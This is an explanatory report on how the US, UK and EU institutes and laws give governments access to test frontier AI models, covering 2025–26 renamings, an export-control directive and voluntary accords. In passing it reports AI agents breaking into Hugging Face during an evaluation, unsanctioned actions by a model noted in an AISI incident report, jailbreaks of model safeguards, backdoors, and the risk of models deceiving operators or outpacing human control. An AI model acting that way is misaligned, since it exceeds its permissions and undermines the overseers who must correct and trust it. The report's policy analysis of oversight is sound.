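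For joint research, the US centre can use a more formal contract, the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 so that federal laboratories could work with companies. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and facilities. The partner can also contribute money, but the laboratory can't pay the partner. The law protects trade secrets that the partner brings to the work, and lets the laboratory keep some of the results confidential for up to five years. The centre has a CRADA with Scale AI, the company it developed the DualChem chemistry test with. Such an agreement gives the centre questions and expertise it might not have in-house, but it doesn't give either partner a right to test a third company's unreleased model.

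Parliament has also not given Britain's AISI the power to demand access to models. AISI does get access in practice, including to the strongest American models.

A company that refuses to let an institute test its model breaks no law in either country. It could still lose the institute's help in finding flaws, along with some goodwill in government. In the United States, the events of 2026 made the loss of goodwill look much more serious.

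### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. It works in four steps:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) runs a classified set of tests of cyber abilities, and its director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
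- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum. They end at the first release to outside partners, which may come well before the public launch. Officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

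Only cyber abilities count towards the definition, so a model that was worryingly good at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The order also gave the US centre a minor role. It put the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) in charge, and directed them to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI, which already had agreements with five leading developers.

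The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lawyers advising companies still saw reasons to join the review. Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* notes that the review offers incentives to developers who join. Mondaq warns that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

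The administration has not published the scheme's detailed rules, so outsiders can't use them to judge how voluntary it is. On 4 August, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that officials had gone through the framework that day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and that it was unclear whether the text was final. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote that the administration had reportedly finalised the framework in early August and declined to make it public. The order includes confidentiality and intellectual property protections for developers, but no provision for what happens if the government dislikes what it finds.

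### How the US government withdrew two models

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could act against a model without any testing law. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

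The department used export controls, which limit what American companies may send or reveal to foreigners. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can privately "inform" a company that a particular transaction needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department sends such unpublished letters fairly regularly, for example about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The breadth of this letter was unprecedented, since it covered every foreigner in the world.

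*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds given in the letter. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds required the department to interpret its powers in new ways. It treated the model itself as a controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had dealt with model weights. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, even though a user who sends prompts never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access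 Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department had no such power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

The public evidence about the danger is contradictory. Mayer Brown cites press reports that another US company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards that allowed users to do things such as find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also says the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too. Anthropic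 had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders cannot check either account.

Fable 5 had been through voluntary testing. Anthropic says that in the weeks before launch the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff spent a total of thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested up to December 2025, so Fable's safeguards were probably stronger than most, as Anthropic claims. The company still received the directive. The voluntary process included no agreed standard for how weak a safeguard must be before the government may act, and the department had never published one.

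On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls altogether, and DW reported that Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. Anthropic was also to cooperate with the government on a protocol. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The withdrawal removed the directive that the customer's lawsuit challenged, so the courts may never decide whether the department had the power it used.

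None of this contradicted the executive order of 2 June. The order says only that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. A later section preserves any authority that other laws, including export control law, give to a department. Joining the voluntary review therefore doesn't protect a developer from a compulsory order under another law.

The episode also gave other companies a stronger reason to comply with government requests. On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI said that it had shown GPT-5.6 to the government and, at the government's request, would first release it only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step. It released the model more widely on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month. No law required either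 company to do this, but both had just watched a competitor lose its main products for almost three weeks. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls and the unpublished framework together amount to de facto licensing. That seems right about the pressure on companies, although a real licensing system would have published criteria and a way to appeal.

### The September accord

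Concern about AI systems acting outside their makers' control grew after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. On 29 September, President Trump met leading AI executives and published an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Microsoft did not sign it, although it has a testing agreement with the US centre.

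Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the main commitments are for each company to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and have a board committee examine the internal and external auditors' reports. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that the controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and that companies should give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking.

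These commitments rely on company boards and auditors and don't promise government testers any access. Auditors check whether a company follows its own controls, which could be weak, while institutes measure what a model can do.

Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that somebody would be named within days to oversee it. ABC News reported that by 8 November the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

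Earlier promises of this kind have a mixed record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on the eight commitments they had made to President Biden in 2023. Scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The study could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would have scored too low. Outsiders trying to hold companies to the 2026 accord will also have to rely on what the companies disclose.

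### What the EU AI Office can demand

Under the AI Act, a 2024 European Union law, the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

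Four articles of the Act deal with enforcement:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation, its test results and any other information needed to judge whether it is complying.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can do so if the documents are not enough to settle whether the developer is complying, or in order to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including to source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work.
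- Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is €15 million for developers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could face up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing to hand over documents or give access, as well as for breaking the underlying rules. Developers can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

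Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission can enforce them, including by fines, only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus, would mainly delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and would not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

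The Commission also invited developers to sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined. It still has the same legal duties in the EU and has to show by other means that it meets them, whereas in Britain or the United States its refusal would have left it with nothing further to do.

The EU's powers are weakest before a model's release, because the AI Office can insist on access mostly after a model goes on sale in Europe. The Act doesn't require approval before release, and it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A developer that keeps a powerful model for internal use, or launches it everywhere except Europe, may stay largely out of the AI Office's reach. AISI and the US centre regularly see models before release, and do much of their most useful work then, but they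 can't require developers to give them access.

### Bills in Washington and London

On 25 June 2026, while the export controls were still in force, the science committee of the US House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to give the US centre a statutory footing, meaning that a minister or president couldn't abolish it alone. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, sponsored the bill, which had support from both parties. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee put off deciding how much money to authorise and whether to cap the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

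A law of this kind would protect the centre's existence but would not by itself entitle it to test anyone's model. Obernolte's other bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is more ambitious. The text dated 22 July would "provide for Federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier artificial intelligence", and the bill's full title refers to independent evaluation and reporting.

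After the committee vote, the bill for the centre still needed the approval of the full House and the Senate. At the end of September, Duball said that Congress was at an impasse on AI and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". In November, the centre was operating under the name CAISSI, which the administration had chosen, and still had no statute of its own.

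British politicians have asked for legislation since before the 2024 election. In May of that year, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* that it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release. It wanted the next government to name any developer that refused, and to be ready to legislate. Public naming is a mild sanction, but it would have given developers some reason to allow testing.

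The Labour government that took office in July 2024 used its first King's Speech, which sets out plans for new laws, to say it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The first change would have mattered for AISI's access to models and the second for its independence. The government has not brought forward such a bill.

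In March 2025, Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, reintroduced a private member's bill that would create a new AI Authority and require businesses that develop or use AI to accept audits by third parties approved by a regulator. The bill would give AISI no new power. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support, which this one does not have.

### Compulsion or consent

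One argument for compulsory access is that the companies with most to hide can refuse voluntary testing. A careful developer that agrees to testing gives up staff time and may have to launch later, while a careless one can avoid both by refusing. Institute staff may also soften their findings or leave them unpublished, even if nobody asks them to, because a harsh report might lose the institute access to the next model. A legal right of access would remove that worry, provided that ministers did not pressure the institute themselves.

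The June 2026 directive added to the case for a testing law, because it showed that companies could be compelled without one and could not predict when. Anthropic, which was subject to the directive, objected to it but said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security's analysis concludes that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except one-off private directives. Mayer Brown points out that the department could at least publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, so that every developer would know whether its models were affected.

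Defenders of voluntary testing can point to the quality of the access the institutes already get. Developers often supply versions without safeguards, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 without the power to demand any of them. Testers also need help that is hard to require by law. Problems like o1's trouble with tools in the 2024 tests are much easier to solve if the developer's engineers talk openly, and a company that expects a fine will reply through its lawyers. Companies also benefit from cooperating. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, OpenAI says the federal government has things no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence.

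This argument supports the claim that cooperation is valuable better than the claim that it depends on the absence of a law. Consent has not always brought deep access, since AISI says it often can't fine-tune the models it tests. Some of the cooperation so far was probably due partly to the threat of compulsion, which American companies had more reason to take seriously after June 2026.

A law could set minimum requirements for access and leave the rest to voluntary agreement. It might specify which models it covers, how many weeks before release a developer must provide them, which versions it must provide, how testers must protect trade secrets, and how a company can appeal. Developers could still choose whether to offer engineers' help, share early prototypes or take part in joint research. The EU's rules already combine compulsion and cooperation to some extent, because the AI Office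 can hold a structured dialogue with a developer before demanding access. A government could also give the power to punish developers to a separate office, so that they can speak frankly with testers.

A law making testing compulsory would be easier to write in the United States than in Britain. Most of the leading developers are American, and Britain's main leverage over them is access to its market. If Parliament made testing compulsory, a company could respond by launching late in Britain or by cutting AISI's access to the minimum the law required. That is a real risk for AISI, which now sees many of the strongest models before release. This argument against compulsory testing is much weaker in the United States, where the government has already shown that it can make a model unavailable to everyone.

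## What changed when Britain's institute turned from safety to security?

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. Ministers took bias and freedom of speech out of its remit and gave it new work on crime. Most of its other research continued, and its work on keeping advanced AI under human control grew. Kyle never brought forward the bill that would have moved the institute to arm's length from ministers.

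### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Ministers gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples.

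AISI was to set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Among other subjects, the team would study how to stop people from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Ministers also planned to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for making such images. AISI would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

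Ministers also stated plainly that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", because it would concentrate on the most serious risks. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained further in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the change brought AISI into line with what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no survey, and that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also told AISI to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

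Kyle kept the subject of risks from the models themselves, which the new name might have seemed to exclude. He told Onwurah that such risks might arise as well as those from people misusing the models, and that the country must not ignore this possibility.

The meaning of "security" had therefore changed. In AISI's founding paper of 2023, "AI security" meant roughly protecting AI systems from attack and theft. By 2025 it meant protecting the country from people who misuse AI and possibly from AI itself, a definition broad enough to include most of what the institute already did.

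That helps explain how Kyle could announce a new direction and also say that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. That fairly describes the tests AISI had published in most detail, such as the o1 test, which concentrated on skills like hacking. But the founding paper gave effects on society the same standing as weapons and cybercrime.

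### The growth agenda and Anthropic

The government renamed the institute a few weeks after launching its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to build up the British AI industry and spread the use of AI. Kyle linked the two in a written statement, repeated in the House of Lords as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He argued that none of the promised prosperity was possible without reducing the risks. The economic motive wasn't new, since ministers had argued in 2023 that people would use AI more if it was safer.

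The commercial partnership that ministers announced alongside the renaming was new. The government's Sovereign AI unit had agreed with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests, to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Ministers wanted similar agreements with other leading AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company looked forward to exploring how its model Claude could help government agencies and would keep working with AISI on evaluations.

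This was separate from Anthropic's testing arrangements, but it meant that the same department now tested Anthropic's models and hoped for the company's help with growth. A harsh test result could therefore embarrass ministers as well as Anthropic. There is no public sign that AISI has been lenient with Anthropic as a result. In its 2026 incident report, AISI attributed most of the unsanctioned actions to an Anthropic model.

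### AISI's research before and after

Comparing the 2023 plan with what AISI has done since is the best check on Kyle's claim that the work wouldn't change. By mid-2026, AISI's examples of its research areas were cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Alignment research covers how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to improve this. Control research covers how people can oversee a system and limit what it does even if it is somewhat misaligned.

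| Subject | In the 2023 plan? | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with hacking, chemistry and biology | Yes | Continued, with harder cyber tests |
| Strength of safeguards | Yes | Continued |
| Loss of control | Yes | Continued under alignment, control and autonomy |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Continued as human influence |
| Privacy | Yes | Not among the listed areas, though a joint exercise in July 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information |
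| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Ministers removed it |
| Images of child sexual abuse | Not mentioned | New criminal misuse team |

So Kyle was mostly right about the work, apart from bias and the additions on crime. The research on society is the most surprising part to have continued. AISI's large experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive appeared in *Science*, and its home page still featured them in autumn 2026. In June 2026 AISI published a benchmark based on how real users probe an AI system's identity, in five languages and in speech and text. Neither project is about security in the ordinary sense. A study of how chatbots change people's opinions is also about as politically sensitive as a study of bias, so ministers can't have been avoiding every sensitive subject.

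Loss of control became more prominent. On 11 March 2025, less than a month after the renaming, AISI set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. In March 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that many experts took the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously and that AISI was researching it (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In May 2026 AISI published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

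AISI also followed Kyle's instruction to test models wherever they came from. In 2026 it compared the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, and estimated that they were only four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability.

AISI's list of research areas doesn't include how many people work on each, which makes it hard to say how far its priorities moved towards cyber and crime. The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 by mid-2026, so the team studying human influence could have grown while becoming a smaller share of the institute.

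### Grants and the Alignment Project

AISI has also begun to fund other people's research. In April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, it announced 20 grants for systemic safety, research on making society more resilient to AI. That July it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with partners including Canada's institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By mid-2026 AISI said it could mobilise more than £15 million in grants across all its programmes.

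The Alignment Project is probably the clearest evidence that the institute kept working on safety after dropping the word from its name. Alignment is the central problem of AI safety in the older sense, and it would exist even if nobody tried to misuse a model. Funding alignment research also changes the institute's role. Testers can report that a model behaves badly, but someone has to work out how to make it behave better, and companies may neglect research that doesn't help their next product.

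Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praise AISI's record but warn against overstretching its technical staff, and say it should avoid, for example, becoming a research funder. They have a point about staff time, since judging alignment proposals takes the same rare expertise as designing tests. But choosing a good project takes much less time than carrying it out, so grants may still be an efficient use of experts' time.

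### The argument about bias

Critics immediately objected to the removal of bias from the institute's remit. One, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, accepted that national security was an essential duty of government and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable", but was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly excluded bias. The critic said this risked leaving unaddressed a range of harms that the government had promised to tackle through the institute, and that there was still a need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

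Suppose a company is about to release a model that tends to rank people with foreign-sounding names lower when employers use it to sort job applications. Under the 2023 plan, AISI might have found this bias before release and told the company. After February 2025, looking for such bias was no longer its job. Rejected applicants would be unlikely to discover the bias themselves, because they see only the rejection.

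The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) raises a different objection, focused on the partnership with the defence laboratory. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, took the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It argued that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities that themselves threaten national security. This objection concerns how the government uses AI more than how AISI tests it, but a tester that works closely with defence officials might find it harder to criticise their use of a model.

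Kyle said his department had other programmes to address bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that systems are trustworthy. He described neither as a programme for testing frontier models before release, so on his account Britain kept public programmes on bias but had no public body testing unreleased models for it.

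A better defence of the narrower remit is that testing for bias needs a government laboratory less than testing for weapons risks does. University researchers can test a released model for discrimination without the classified knowledge that justified a government laboratory. If AISI can hire only so many people, it makes sense for them to do what others can't. However, outside researchers would still be unable to find problems before release, and a company can refuse to give them the data they need.

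Supporters can also argue that the narrower remit protected the institute politically. Bias and free speech are partisan subjects, particularly in the United States, where most of the companies AISI depends on are based. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order the month before the renaming. A British body that published findings on the racial or political bias of American chatbots would have been easy for politicians in Washington to attack, and it had no legal right to access new models from the companies.

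This is plausible but hard to test. AISI has survived under three prime ministers from two parties, but the Labour government had promised to strengthen it before anyone narrowed its remit, so it may never have been in danger at home. The new remit also didn't fully protect its access to American models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a *Politico* report from September 2026 that the White House had asked leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days. A body that tests only for security risks may even be more exposed to such requests, because a foreign government can treat the abilities being tested as national secrets.

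### Leadership and place in government

AISI's leaders in mid-2026 came from both the intelligence services and AI research. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

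Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By late November AISI's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

The department around the institute changed even more. AISI began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff were civil servants answering to a minister. Within days of becoming Prime Minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham merged that department with the business department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across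 government. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned a place, according to Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

At the end of November AISI's website still placed it in the old department, but in practice it seems to have moved closer to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office announced Leung's new post, and the AI Taskforce she advises belongs to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Closeness to a prime minister gives an institute influence, but it is the opposite of the arm's-length status Kyle proposed in 2024. AISI has no basis in statute, so Burnham could rearrange the government around it without asking Parliament.

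### The directors' letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about the pace of AI development. The next day he read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, and his office published the whole letter that afternoon. The MP who asked about AI posted the transcript (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

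The directors saw evidence that AI companies were speeding up development by using existing models to help build new ones. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement (recursive self-improvement). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They had no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They concluded, again stressing their uncertainty, that if nothing changed, AI's abilities might grow faster than people's "ability to oversee and control them".

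Burnham was less guarded than the directors. He told the committee that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes this phrase to AISI, but in Byrne's transcript it is not in the passages Burnham read from the letter.

Some of the evidence came from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of its research and development. AISI can measure a model's hacking skills itself, but it depends largely on what companies choose to reveal to find out how much AI is accelerating their internal work.

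Burnham used the hearing to propose four principles for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps while embedded in the companies.
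- **AI for good:** society gets the most benefit from AI, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

He hopes to turn these into an agreement called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's help to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluation. Writing international standards may change the institute's job more than the new name did, because until now it has mainly done research and testing.

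The principles don't give AISI any power over companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would follow them, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that even some people in the industry were worried and wanted governments to intervene.

### A safety warning from a security institute

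The danger the directors described requires no attack. It comes from the ordinary work of AI companies, which are building systems faster than anyone is learning to control them. In 2023 most people would have called this a safety problem, and the UK government anticipated it in the institute's founding paper, writing that AISI's evaluations might track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones. The government still cared about the risk of losing control of AI after it renamed the institute.

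The letter doesn't address the main concern of the 2025 critics. If "security" can cover a machine that escapes human control, the word itself didn't require leaving bias out. Ministers ranked risks by how severe they might become, and put a possible catastrophe ahead of smaller harms that are already happening. That is a defensible way to use a small expert staff, but ministers could have argued for it openly under the old name.

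The letter is also weaker evidence of the institute's independence than it might seem, because it supported what Burnham wanted to say. He had said in September that AI would be at the top of his G20 agenda, and the letter reached him the day before he launched his principles. It did conflict with the government's message about confidence and growth, since a warning that AI may outrun human control is unlikely to encourage people to use it. A harder test of independence would be a letter criticising one of the government's own AI policies, though the Prime Minister could decide not to publish such a letter.

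## How was the US institute renamed, redirected and led?

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new tasks. In autumn 2026, after President Trump told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It stayed inside NIST throughout and kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but its stated purpose shifted from safety towards American competitiveness.

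The government itself announced the 2025 orders and tasks. Information about the threatened layoffs, the removal of a director in April 2026 and the White House's growing role comes mainly from journalists, who often relied on unnamed officials.

### How the institute survived early 2025

The institute stayed open after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, because President Biden's order had given NIST much of its AI safety work but had not created the institute. Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That criticism fits the reports that Biden's order required better than the institute.

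Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February. The institute's staff were not invited to that month's AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

Axios also reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, federal workers who are new to their posts and easier to dismiss than established staff. Most of the institute's employees were on probation because the institute was so new, so the firings could have removed most of its staff.

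Outside groups objected immediately. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that closing the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the cuts would badly damage the government's ability to study AI risks when it most needed the expertise.

By 4 March the institute had escaped the cuts for the time being. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes this to resistance in Congress, general support from the technology industry, and the technical skills of the staff. Companies evidently found the testing useful, or at least harmless. Their support was a little awkward for a body that is supposed to check the industry, because it gave the institute one more reason not to antagonise them.

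Elon Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting programme that threatened the institute. His AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute, so the institute's staff were dealing with a company whose owner might help decide whether they kept their jobs. NIST did not announce a testing agreement with xAI until May 2026.

### The new mission of June 2025

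Lutnick announced the first change of name on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by them. This was an odd description of the institute, which had only ever offered voluntary guidelines and tests. Lutnick also set out six tasks for CAISI, which can be compared fairly exactly with the founding aims.

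| Subject | Founding aims, 2023–24 | CAISI's tasks, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Tests of advanced models | Yes | Kept: CAISI leads the unclassified tests |
| Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Yes | Kept, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Models that evade human control by deception | Named as a danger in Biden's order | Not mentioned for American models |
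| Standards | For safety, security and testing | Security guidelines, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Places where researchers can test models | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Not a separate task | Compare them with American models and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other governments | Work closely with allies | Resist foreign regulation of American technology |

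(A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a system misbehave when someone gives it a secret signal.)

In Lutnick's statement, the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. The practical effect was smaller than that suggests, because the institute was already testing for cyber and weapons risks more than any others. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the change as a stronger focus on the potential of commercial AI, while CAISI continued to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

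The phrase "demonstrable risks" may have mattered more than the loss of the word "safety". A tester can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code by asking for some, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a model would deceive its operators given the chance. Lutnick's list treats "covert, malicious behavior" as something to look for in adversaries' systems, though the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were American. The wording left room for other risks, since cyber, biological and chemical dangers were only examples. Still, Britain's AISI expanded its research on loss of control in the same year, while CAISI's published tasks didn't mention it.

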